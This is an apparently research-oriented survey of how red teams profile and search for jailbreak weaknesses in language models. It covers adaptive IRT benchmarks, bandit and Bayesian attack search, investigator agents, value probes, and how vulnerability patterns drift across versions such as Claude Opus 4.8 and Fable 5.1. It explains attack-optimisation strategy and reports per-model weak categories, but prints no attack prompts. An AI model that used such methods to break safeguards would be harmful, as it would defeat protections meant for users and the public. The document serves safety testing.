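An adaptive test uses these formulas to pick each probe. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, start with an ability estimate of θ = 0. They send the probe that would be most informative at that ability, check whether the response is safe, update θ, and repeat. The measure of how informative a probe would be is its Fisher information,

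I = a² × P × (1 − P).

P × (1 − P) is largest when P is 0.5, so a good probe is one that the model is about equally likely to pass or fail. It should also have a high discrimination. For a model with an estimated ability of 0.3, the values for four probes are:

| Difficulty b | Discrimination a | Chance of a safe response | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 91% | 0.08 |
| 0 | 1 | 57% | 0.24 |
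| 2 | 1 | 15% | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 8% | 0.31 |

The test would send the last probe, although its difficulty is a worse match than that of the second.

The standard error of θ is about 1 ÷ √(total information so far). A probe with a = 1 can add at most 0.25 to that total, so reaching a standard error of 0.5 takes at least 16 of them. With a = 2, four could be enough. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) use the standard error to decide when to stop. They also choose at random among the five most informative questions, so that the test doesn't rely too heavily on one type. On a benchmark of 5,600 common-sense questions, their test needed 41 questions.

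In an adaptive test, θ is the profile and the information formula is the selection rule. This rule picks the probe that best measures θ, whereas an attacker looking for a success would send the probe with the lowest chance of a safe response. The two rules agree in the example above, but if the last probe had a discrimination of 1, the test would choose the second probe and the attacker would choose the third.

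Spagliardi and colleagues extended *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), an adaptive test for capabilities, to six safety benchmarks. They checked how closely the ranking of ten held-out models on a shortened test matched their ranking on the full benchmark. In the table, the last two columns give the rank correlation for the adaptive test and for the same number of random probes:

| Benchmark | Full size | Probes used | Adaptive | Random |
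|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The largest saving is on AIR-Bench, where six probes replace 5,694. On HarmBench, random probes do as well as adaptively selected ones, so most of the saving comes from asking fewer questions. On SafetyBench, adaptive selection beats random selection when there are few probes but falls behind as more are added. Random selection reaches a correlation of 0.9 with about 556 probes.

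*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found a similar pattern when it predicted scores instead of rankings. On three benchmarks, including HarmBench, ten adaptive probes gave 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones and cut the cost of a test by 97% to 99%. With 25 probes, adaptive selection gave 4% to 21% less error. With 50, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

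These savings don't account for calibration. Testing 192 models on 5,255 probes takes about a million responses, and the resulting difficulty estimates apply only to models like the ones tested. Spagliardi and colleagues therefore recommend the method for benchmarks that testers will use repeatedly. Adaptive tests also give different models different questions, which makes direct comparison harder (*Are We Testing Too Much?*, 2026). A fixed set of informative probes avoids this problem and saves nearly as much, from 80% to 99.8% in the study by Spagliardi and colleagues.

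### How many abilities do safety benchmarks measure?

A single θ makes sense only if robustness is a single trait. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found three factors across its benchmarks: refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Some criteria favoured two factors and others favoured three, so the firm conclusion is that there are at least two.

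Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. Scores on two benchmarks of harmful requests correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering the harmless ones. Averaging all three scores therefore partly cancels out the differences in strictness between models. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging raised the rank correlation between a 25-probe test and the full score from 0.79 to 0.96.

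Even one benchmark can mix several abilities. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed the results of 81 models on HarmBench and compared versions of item response theory by the probability each gave to results not used to fit it. The best version with one ability gave the actual results a typical probability of about 72%, compared with about 77% for a version with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text.

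Copyright requests were the exception, as ability on direct requests correlated at 0.79 with ability on requests inside a scenario but only at 0.45 with ability on copyright requests. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. Without the copyright items, two abilities still predicted better than one, but the typical probability rose only from about 75% to 76%. A single level therefore reasonably summarises how a model handles HarmBench's other requests.

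Prediction works less well across different kinds of attack. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, but the second least robust on InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in the data it reads. AgentHarm scores did agree with those from a separate jailbreak test, with a rank correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for the models' general knowledge. The 95% interval is very wide (0.17 to 0.97), but the result fits the idea that a model's tendency to comply with harmful requests carries over from one test of it to another.

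Some benchmarks no longer distinguish between models. Stewart and colleagues found that almost every model passed almost every item on three other refusal datasets, with safe responses to 92% to 94% of items. By the information formula, a probe that a model passes 99% of the time provides only 4% as much information as one it passes half the time. Short tests for newer, more robust models will therefore need harder probes.

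### From an overall level to a specific weakness

The Rasch model can't represent a weakness that only one target has. Since the probability of a safe response depends only on the target's ability minus the probe's difficulty (θ − b), the probe most likely to break one target is also the most likely to break every other. An attacker who relied on the Rasch model would send the same probes in the same order to every target. Adding a discrimination parameter for each probe lets the order vary with ability, but two targets with the same θ still get identical predictions.

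Real models with the same ability fail on different probes. Among 8,911 pairs of models, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found 41 that a 40-probe test couldn't tell apart on any of the eight benchmarks. The models in these pairs still differed on a median of 1,052 probes, about a fifth of the total. Item response theory treats such differences as chance. Some are, since models tested twice on the same benchmark changed their results on a median of 2.8% of the items in one case and 25% in another. But most are probably stable, and an attacker wants to find those specific weaknesses.

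The map could in principle do better, because two models with the same success rate can be far apart on it. But maps from nearly all categories of probe predicted success in the other categories, which Helm and colleagues interpret as a sign that the map captures a general posture rather than weaknesses in particular categories. They used only fixed, single messages, so their results don't show how well a model would resist an attacker who adapts over several turns.

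Knowing a model's overall level of vulnerability can still help a searcher decide where to focus. An attacker choosing among ten models can start with the weakest, and a developer with a hundred configurations can test the most vulnerable first, or borrow a defence that worked on a similar model. But to find out which attack works on a particular target, a searcher has to try attacks on it and learn from the results.

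## How does search learn a target's weaknesses as it goes?

A search can build a profile from the attacks themselves, without separate probes. The simplest such profile is a table that counts tries and successes for each style of attack. Before each attempt, the searcher must choose between repeating the style that has worked best so far (exploitation) and trying others that might work better (exploration). A rule for balancing the two is called a bandit algorithm, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds can learn about each one only by playing it.

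### The cost of a wrong profile

Suppose three styles of attack succeed 2%, 5% and 20% of the time against a target. If attempts are independent, the average number needed for a first success is 1 divided by the success rate. A searcher who picks styles at random succeeds 9% of the time, the average of the three rates, and needs about 11 attempts. A searcher who has a correct profile and always uses the best style needs 5, while one who always uses the weakest style because the profile is wrong needs 50.

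A wrong profile therefore harms the search far more than a correct one helps it. Assuming a profile is either correct or wrong, following it without question beats choosing at random only if it has at least an 86% chance of being correct.

Exploration makes a wrong profile less costly. Under the ε-greedy rule, the searcher picks a style at random in a share ε of attempts and otherwise uses the one that looks best. If the profile never changes, the average numbers of attempts are:

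| Random share (ε) | Correct profile | Wrong profile | Chance of being correct needed to beat random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 50 | 86% |
| 20% | 5.6 | 29 | 77% |
| 50% | 6.9 | 18 | 63% |
| 100% | 11 | 11 | – |

With ε at 20%, exploration adds only 0.6 attempts when the profile is correct and saves about 21 when it is wrong.

A searcher with many requests to try can also correct the profile. In 150 attempts with ε at 20%, the random picks alone have an 87% chance of producing at least one success with the best style. One such success will usually be enough to move the search away from the weakest style.

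The ε-greedy rule explores blindly, so a style with 200 failures is as likely to get a random attempt as one that the searcher has hardly tried. The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) favours styles with little data. It picks the style i with the highest value of

sᵢ ÷ nᵢ + c × √(ln t ÷ nᵢ),

where sᵢ is the number of successes in nᵢ tries, t is the total number of attempts so far, and c, often √2, sets how much to explore. The first term is the observed success rate, and the second is a bonus that shrinks as the style gets more tries. Suppose that after 30 attempts one style has succeeded in 0 of 5 tries, another in 1 of 10 and another in 3 of 15. Their values are 1.17, 0.92 and 0.87, so UCB next tries the style that has never worked.

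### Choosing among attack styles

*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) applied both rules to ten styles of attack. It first trained ten variants of a small model, each to write attacks in one style, and rewarded them for every prompt that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe. This training didn't involve the target, so it could only make the attackers better in general. The method learns about the target only through the bandit, which picks a variant for each attempt.

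This makes it possible to separate the two gains. With one attempt at each of 104 harmful requests, the success rates against Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Attacker | Random style | Style chosen by the bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained | 55.8% | 58.7% |

The bandit added 12 percentage points for the untrained attacker but only 3 for the trained one. The 3-point gain came from three requests and could easily be chance. Training added 17 points without the bandit and 8 with it. On this target, then, training a better general attacker helped more than learning about the target.

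The bandit might help more when it has several attempts at each request. Against GPT-4o, Ziakas and colleagues compared their method with two others that write attacks for a different model and reuse them:

| Method | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPrompter | 27.8% | 68.9% |
| Atoxia | 48.2% | 82.4% |
| Red-Bandit, ε-greedy | 36.6% | 85.6% |
| Red-Bandit, UCB | 29.8% | 93.3% |

Exploration lowered the success rate with one attempt but raised it over ten. However, ten attempts in varied styles might do well with any profile or none, and UCB used its most frequent style in only 24% of its attempts. The comparison with random styles covers only single attempts, so it can't show whether knowledge of GPT-4o contributed to the 93.3%. All these rates come from keyword matching, which misses newer kinds of refusal.

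Ziakas and colleagues also treat the bandit's choices as a diagnosis, since it should use a style more often if the target is vulnerable to it. If so, ε-greedy and UCB should identify the same weakness. They agreed on the most-used style for Llama-3.1-8B, but not for any of the three OpenAI models. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, ε-greedy used one style in 71% of its attempts, while UCB used it in only 10%. An ε-greedy search can settle on whichever style happens to succeed early. UCB used the same style most often on all three OpenAI models, so its choices revealed little about how those models differ. Trying every style equally often and reporting the success rates would give a better diagnosis, though a less efficient attack.

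### Learning from similar attempts

A table of success rates is no use when there are millions of options, because the searcher can't try each one even once. The searcher then has to predict how an untried attempt will do from the results of similar ones. Lee and colleagues did this in 2023 with a method called Bayesian red teaming. It starts from a pool of up to a million messages, tries a random sample, and scores how offensive the target's replies are. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that expects similar inputs to get similar scores, then predicts the score of each untried message and how uncertain that prediction is. The method next sends the message x with the highest expected improvement,

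EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − f⁺, 0)],

where f(x) is the message's unknown score and f⁺ is the best score so far. The scores include a penalty for resembling earlier successes, which stops the search from finding the same failure repeatedly.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on BlenderBot-3B, an early chatbot, with a limit of 20,000 queries. The table shows the share of messages that drew an offensive reply:

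| Pool of messages | Random | Most offensive first | Bayesian search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by Bloom | 0.8% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Generated by OPT-66B | 4.2% | 41.5% | 52.5% |
| ConvAI2 | 1.1% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 25.2% | 57.2% | 57.5% |

"Most offensive first" ignores the target's replies and sends the messages that a classifier rates most offensive. It still achieved 60% to 100% of the Bayesian search's gain over random choice, so learning from the target's replies explains less than half of the gain on every pool.

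The result for GPT-3 was very different. When the task was to continue a text, sending the most offensive texts first produced toxic output 24.0% of the time, compared with 34.1% for texts chosen at random. The Bayesian search used the same offensiveness ratings and reached 59.1%. The reasonable assumption that more offensive texts produce more toxic output was wrong for this model and task, and the search could correct it only by learning from the model's replies.

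Another version of the method also edits the messages. On the Bloom pool, it succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 12.0% for a model fine-tuned on messages that had already worked, even though the fine-tuned model had the target's replies to the entire pool. Its successes were also more varied, scoring 46 for shared wording against the fine-tuned model's 59. But editing also gives the search many more messages to choose from, so better knowledge of the target can't explain all of the improvement.

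Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, combined this kind of prediction with a bandit. Their method draws on a library of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics, which make about 670 million pairs. An existing method, WildTeaming, picks pairs at random and has an attacking model turn them into prompts. The new method samples 500 pairs before each attempt, and a small neural network predicts how likely each is to succeed. For each pair k, the method draws a random score

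r̂ₖ ~ N(μₖ, σₖ²),

where μₖ is the network's prediction and σₖ² is its uncertainty. It uses the pair with the highest draw, then trains the network on the judge's verdict. This rule is called Thompson sampling. A pair unlike any tried before has a large σₖ², so it sometimes gets a high draw even if its prediction is poor. Increasing all the uncertainties makes the search explore more.

In 10,000 attempts on Llama-3-70B, the results were:

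| Method | Successes | Different requests among them | Similarity of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 876 | 864 | 0.26 |
| Bandit, more exploration | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.27 |
| Bandit, more exploitation | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.35 |

The exploiting bandit had about five times as many successes as random choice, but they covered only 22% more requests. The exploring bandit had a much lower attack success rate than the exploiting bandit but covered 53% more requests than random choice. The exploring bandit is therefore the better choice for a red team that wants to know which harmful requests its model will answer.

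The exploiting bandit narrowed its choice of requests much more than its choice of tactics. Zymet and colleagues take this as a sign that the targets' safeguards depend more on the kind of request than on the tactic. If so, the bandit mostly learned which requests a target would answer, and that doesn't help an attacker who wants an answer to one particular request.

They also tested that situation, with 400 HarmBench requests that the bandit couldn't change. It got Llama-3-70B to answer 93.4% of them, compared with 67.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo, the best of the earlier methods. But it had up to 150 attempts at each request, and a tactic that works 2% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 150 independent attempts. The comparison also doesn't include choosing tactics at random, so it doesn't show how much learning about the target contributed.

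### Profiles in words and in memory

Brown and colleagues write profiles in sentences, a method they call task elicitation. In one experiment, they showed the profiling model either which of the target's answers were wrong along with its written reasoning, only which answers were wrong, or a random selection of questions. The profiling model wrote consistently harder questions about law when it saw the reasoning. The reasoning gave no consistent advantage on questions about politeness or common misconceptions, so more information about the target didn't always lead to a better search.

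Using a stronger profiling model also nearly doubled both targets' scores on a test of how badly their forecasts break the rules of probability. GPT-4o's inconsistency score was 0.62 when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the questions and 0.33 when Llama-3.1-70B did. With Llama-3.1-70B as the target, the scores were 0.71 and 0.37. The method also takes a lot of computation, using about a million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one) to produce some 50 successful questions.

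Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRedTeamer*, keep a numerical record instead. Their system stores the success rate and cost of each attack and combination of attacks, and a model consults this memory when it chooses what to try next. A separate agent reads research papers and adds new attacks to the library. On 240 HarmBench requests to Llama-3.1-70B, the results were:

| Method | Success rate | Model calls per request | Model calls beforehand |
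|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 60% | 26 | – |
| TAP | 60% | 762 | – |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67% | 8 | 60,000 |
| AutoRedTeamer | 82% | 14 | 82 |

AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded more often than AutoRedTeamer on GPT-4o (76% versus 69%), but AutoRedTeamer needed far less preparation. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AutoRedTeamer succeeded 28% of the time, and none of the other three exceeded 5%.

Much of this lead may come from the attack library, which started with a jailbreak prompt an expert had written for use on any model. That prompt alone succeeded 63% of the time on Llama-3.1-70B, more than PAIR or TAP, and 14% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without the attacks its agent had added, AutoRedTeamer's success rate on Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to 75%. That seven-point gain therefore came from having a larger library, which is useful against any target.

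### Attackers trained to produce a behaviour

Knowledge of a target can also be in the attacker's weights. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained "investigator" models that receive a desired response and write a prompt to produce it. The training has three steps:

1. Send ordinary prompts to the target, record its responses, and train the investigator to work backwards from a response to its prompt.
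2. Have the investigator propose several prompts for a desired response, and train it to prefer those that make the response more likely.
3. Repeat step 2 with a penalty for prompts like those that earlier versions of the investigator would write.

If x is the prompt and y the desired response, the reward in step 3 is

log p(y | x) − λ log q(x | y),

where p is the probability that the target gives y in response to x, q is the probability that earlier versions would propose x, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Calculating p requires the target's output probabilities, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show.

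The method uses two models to search for a behaviour that someone has only described, such as repeating a particular misconception. One model writes a response that fits the description, and the other looks for a prompt that would produce this response.

On 50 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, taking the best of 25 prompts for each, the success rate was 42% after step 1 and 98% after step 2. It stayed at 98% after step 3, but the prompts became more varied, with their entropy rising from 0.30 to 2.08. For behaviours specified by a description, the investigators succeeded on 85% of false claims and 81% of behaviours taken from a manual of mental disorders.

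These gains could come from learning about Llama or from learning to write better attacks. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an attacker can improve without a profile. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write attacks for any goal described in words. For goals used in training, its average success rate rose from 34% to 85% on two targets, at most one of which had been involved in its training. For new goals, where the researchers judged success by a different method, the rate rose only from 21% to 29%. The successful attacks were slightly less varied than before training. A method that both trains its attacker and profiles the target should therefore be compared with the same trained attacker without the profile.

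### What internal access adds

The methods so far learn from a target's outputs, whereas *Value Probes* reads its activations to predict where a conversation is heading. An auditing model proposes messages to the target, and a judge scores each reply for a behaviour such as sycophancy or blackmail. The value of the conversation at turn t is

Vₜ = rₜ + 0.9 × Vₜ₊₁,

where rₜ is the judge's score at that turn. If the behaviour will appear three turns later with a score of 1, and the conversation ends there, the current value is 0.9³, or 0.73, even though nothing has happened yet. The researchers fit a linear formula, called a value probe, that estimates this value from the target's activations. (This kind of probe is a measuring tool and isn't an input to the target.)

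The search keeps four versions of the conversation open. At each turn, the auditor proposes two messages for each version, which gives eight candidates, and the search continues the four with the highest estimated values. The researchers compared this with Petri, a standard auditing tool that lets the auditor decide when to abandon a conversation. They tested three Gemma 3 models for 18 behaviours and gave both methods the same token budget. They scored each audit by its highest judge score, from 0 to 1, which overstates how strongly the target usually shows the behaviour.

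Keeping four conversations at random raised the average outcome by 0.15 to 0.24 over Petri. Choosing them with a value probe instead added another 0.06 to 0.10. So about 60% to 80% of the improvement came from a better search method, which needs no information from the target's activations.

Even the remainder didn't require internal access. When Claude Opus 4.8 chose the conversations by reading the text, average outcomes were within 0.05 of those with the value probes. The probes' main advantage was that they use numbers the target computes anyway, while Claude had to make 288 extra calls per audit. A tester with black-box access could probably get similar results by paying for a capable judge.

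### Steering with another model's profile

The way to find out whether a search benefits from knowledge of its target is to give it another model's profile. The attacker and the number of attempts stay the same, and the searcher compares three success rates:

- success with another model's profile − success with no profile = the gain from knowing what works on models in general
- success with the target's own profile − success with another model's profile = the gain from knowing this target.

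The ablation of personality profiling lacked this control.

Zymet and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close. They trained bandits on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B, then used each on the other model without further training. The success rates were:

| Target | Bandit | Random pairs | Other model's profile | Own profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | More exploitation | 25.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
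| Llama-3-70B | More exploitation | 8.8% | 25.4% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-7B | More exploration | 25.2% | 31.2% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | More exploration | 8.8% | 18.4% | 15.5% |

With the exploiting bandit on Mistral, the profile from Llama gave 96% of the gain over random choice. On Llama, the profile from Mistral gave only 46%, and the target's own profile added another 20 points. This may be because attacks that work on a robust model also tend to work on a weaker one, but not the reverse. If so, a profile of the particular target matters most when the target is hard to break, but two models are too few to establish this.

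The comparison is also unfair to the target's own profile. Its success rates include the early attempts, before the bandit had learned anything, whereas the borrowed profiles were fully trained from the start. This could explain why the borrowed profile did better in the last row, and the 1.2-point difference on Mistral may be an underestimate. A fairer test would train both profiles for equally long, freeze them, and compare them on new requests. It should also borrow profiles from several models, since any one model may be unusually similar to the target or unusually different from it.

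*Value Probes* partly tests whether probes trained on one target's conversations work on another. Probes trained on conversations with the smallest Gemma 3 model did as well on the two larger ones as probes trained on each target's own conversations. They also worked on a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, with an average outcome of 0.79 compared with 0.68 for random choice. But the researchers ran the old conversations through the new target to get its activations, so the probes still used some information about it. All the models also came from one family.

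Li and colleagues tried prompts written for Llama-3.1-8B on other models. The prompts succeeded for 98% of harmful requests on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, but for at most 28% on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The drop might mean that the investigator had learned weaknesses specific to Llama models, or that GPT-4o and Claude were harder to break. To find out which, the researchers would need investigators trained on GPT-4o and Claude.

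The investigator's original training data came from real conversations with chatbots, which may include jailbreaks that people had written. When Li and colleagues replaced these with synthetic conversations, the success rate was still 88% on Llama-3.3-70B but fell to at most 8% on GPT-4o and zero on Claude. The attacks that worked outside the Llama family may therefore have come mostly from existing jailbreaks in the data, and what the investigator learned from Llama itself seems to have been of little use against other models.

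## Does a profile still hold after the model is updated?

Part of a profile usually still holds after an update. The ranking of model families from safest to most vulnerable seems to change slowly, but a model's overall attack success rate can rise or fall sharply between versions, and its weak points can change sharply too. In a 2026 study of three Claude models from Anthropic, the newest was the easiest to break, and the most serious weaknesses differed from model to model.

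### Level, ranking and pattern

An update can change a model's level of vulnerability (its overall attack success rate), its place in a ranking of models, and its pattern of weak points (which requests and attacks succeed). If every developer halved the attack success rate on its model, the ranking would stay the same. If a developer fixed one weakness and accidentally created another of the same size, only the pattern would change. An attacker needs the ranking to choose among ten models and the pattern to attack a single one.

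Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple drift statistic for deployed systems:

D = P(gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)),

where gₜ(x) is the outcome when version t receives the input x. In a jailbreak test the outcomes are success and failure, so D is the share of prompts whose result changes between versions.

Suppose 20 of a tester's 100 prompts work on the old version and 20 work on the new one. If they are the same 20, D, the share of prompts whose result changed, is 0. If only 5 are the same, 15 prompts have stopped working and 15 others have started, so D is 30%. The success rate is 20% both times, but 15 of the 20 successful prompts an attacker saved from the old version no longer work. In general, if the success rates p and q add up to no more than 1, D can be anywhere from |p − q| to p + q.

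In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a short test couldn't tell 41 pairs of models apart, but the models in those pairs still disagreed on about a fifth of the probes. Of these pairs, 24 were snapshots or size variants from the same company.

Some drift is noise. If a prompt works with probability s, two tries on an unchanged model differ with probability 2s(1 − s), which is 50% when s is 0.5. A tester should therefore run the old version twice and use the disagreement between runs as a baseline. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did this when they compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, they found self-disagreement of 2.8% and 7.0%, along with large changes between versions on several tasks. Abbas and colleagues also point out that D misses changes in an answer's content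 when the type of outcome stays the same.

### Retraining on the same data

Updates range from a little extra safety training to a completely new model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much of the pattern survives each kind of change. They started with small models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 different datasets, with three separate runs per dataset. They made two safety-trained versions of each model, changing only the order of the training examples. They then sent each of the 150 resulting models 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each.

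They then calculated, for pairs of models, the correlation between the rates at which each prompt got past refusal, corrected for sampling noise. They also checked whether the best of 91 attack templates on one model was still the best on the other:

| What the two models share | Correlation | Same best template |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 67% |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 27% |
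| Neither | 0.779 | – |

Repeating the safety training left the weak points almost unchanged, but repeating the pretraining changed them nearly as much as switching to different data did. The 0.984 figure is close to a best case for a real update, because developers usually change the safety examples as well as their order.

The pretraining data explained about 49% of the variation in the models' average success rates, the particular run 32%, and the order of the safety examples 19%, although these shares are very uncertain.

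An old profile can still be useful after a new pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on another. The prompts worked 93% as often on a model from a different run on the same data, and 92% as often when the data were different too. Many of these prompts work well against all the models in the study. When the researchers removed the general strength of each template and the general difficulty of each request, the gap in correlation between models that shared a run and models that shared only the data grew from 0.21 to 0.53. So knowledge of one model's peculiarities goes out of date much faster than a list of generally strong attacks.

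The largest models in this study have only 1 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. The judge also missed many refusals, and correcting for this lowers the average success rate from 53% to 28%. But when two of the researchers labelled responses from four models by hand, models from the same run were still more alike than models from different runs.

### Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

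In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three much more capable models at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I): Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and the later point release Fable 5.1. The test used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and 55 subcategories.

An attacking model used two methods on all three targets: TAP, a tree search that develops the most promising of several prompts, and PAP, a one-shot attempt at persuasion. A scoring model flagged possible successes, and five judge models from different companies then reread them. Franco counted a success only if at least four of the five judged the response harmful. The success rates were:

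| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |

The success rate of persuasion halved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then tripled in the next point release. An attacker using a profile of Fable 5 would have dismissed persuasion, which was almost as effective as tree search against the next version.

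Fable 5 had the lowest rate however many judges had to agree. Fable 5.1 was the most vulnerable when at least three judges had to agree, but Opus 4.8 was the most vulnerable when one or two were enough.

Franco also tried fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it into pieces, on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. These succeeded in at most 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts on each model, so a profile that relied on them would be almost useless for attacking either model.

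The pattern changed as well. These are the rates for four of the ten categories, with both attacks combined:

| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Criminal and economic | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Ethical and social | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |

If we use the published counts to rank the ten categories by success rate for each model, the rank correlations between models are only 0.14 to 0.36. These figures are rough because there are only ten categories, but they suggest that one model's weak categories are a poor guide to another's. Still, child safety was the worst category for both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

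The three models' weakest subcategories hardly overlapped. Opus 4.8 did worst on technical requests about cyberattacks. In one of these subcategories, 26.7% of attacks on it succeeded, compared with a total of three successful attacks on the two Fable models. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation (45.6%), and Fable 5 on misinformation (21.7%).

The child safety results also show that a steady combined rate can hide changes in the rates for individual methods. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the combined rate barely moved, but the rate for tree search fell from 10.2% to 5.5% and the rate for persuasion rose from 0.1% to 4.6%.

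The main weakness of the study is that the attacking model changed between rounds. An uncensored Qwen3-32B attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and an uncensored version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B attacked Fable 5.1 some months later. The comparison showing an improvement from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is therefore fair, but the decline in Fable 5.1 could be partly due to a better attacker.

Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised the success rates of both attacks by similar amounts, but the rate for persuasion rose far more. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because good writing may matter more in persuasion, where the attacker gets one try, than in tree search, where it can recover from a weak first draft. The fall in child-safety failures under tree search is better evidence, because a stronger attacker shouldn't make a target look safer. Franco considers the direction of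 the change defensible but its size uncertain. Rerunning the test on Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question, but Franco hasn't done this.

The scoring model for tree search changed too. The judges confirmed 94% of the successes the new scorer flagged for Fable 5.1, compared with 60% of those the old scorer flagged for Fable 5. The new scorer may have flagged only the clearest successes, which would make Fable 5.1's rate for tree search too low.

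Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, which is newer than any model in the study. The rate fell in one release and rose in the next, so these results give little basis for predicting Fable 5.2's rate.

### Refusal rate and robustness

A model can have a low success rate because it rarely replies or because its replies are rarely harmful. The two combine as

success rate = (share of attempts that get a reply) × (share of those replies that are harmful).

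Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of the attempts, Fable 5 to 56.1% and Fable 5.1 to 76.4%. Counting only attempts that got a reply, the success rates were:

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Among tree-search attempts that got a reply, the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 almost disappears, so Fable 5's advantage came mostly from not replying. The published rates imply that Fable 5 replied to about 52% of tree-search attempts and Fable 5.1 to about 73%. That increase accounts for more than half of the rise in tree search's success rate from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 also replied more often under persuasion, but there its replies were about 14 times as likely to be harmful as Fable 5's.

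The distinction matters for anyone who keeps a profile, because the two parts can change separately. If a developer relaxes a filter that had been blocking half of all attempts, the success rate could double without any change to the model. Someone whose profile stores only the overall rate could not foresee this. For an attacker working today, however, the overall rate is what matters, because a blank reply is still a failure.

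The reply-only rates exclude blank responses but include written refusals, because Franco counted any non-empty response as a reply. The three models also replied to different prompts. If Fable 5 tended to leave blank the prompts most likely to break it, its 9.7% is lower than it would have been if it had replied to everything. The similar rates under tree search therefore don't prove that the models are equally robust.

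### Other families and older versions

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compares two generations of four model families that accept images as well as text. Twenty-six professional red teamers wrote 726 prompts, half with images and half without, and both generations received the same prompts. People then gave 82,256 ratings of how harmful the responses were.

Claude models had the lowest attack success rates in both rounds and Pixtral models the highest, but the rates themselves changed. Claude's rose from below 3% with Sonnet 3.5 to about 20% with Sonnet 4.5, and GPT's rose from about 5% with GPT-4o to 27% with GPT-5. The newer Claude and GPT models also refused less often, which may explain part of the rise.

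The exact sizes of these changes are doubtful because the paper is inconsistent. It gives GPT's overall increase as 8%, but the rates it lists imply about 21 percentage points. It also reports that text-only prompts worked better than prompts with images on every model in the first round, but made little difference to most models in the second. However, its first-round rates for GPT, Pixtral and Qwen are higher with images. The order of the families and the rises for Claude and GPT are safer conclusions because they appear in both sets of figures.

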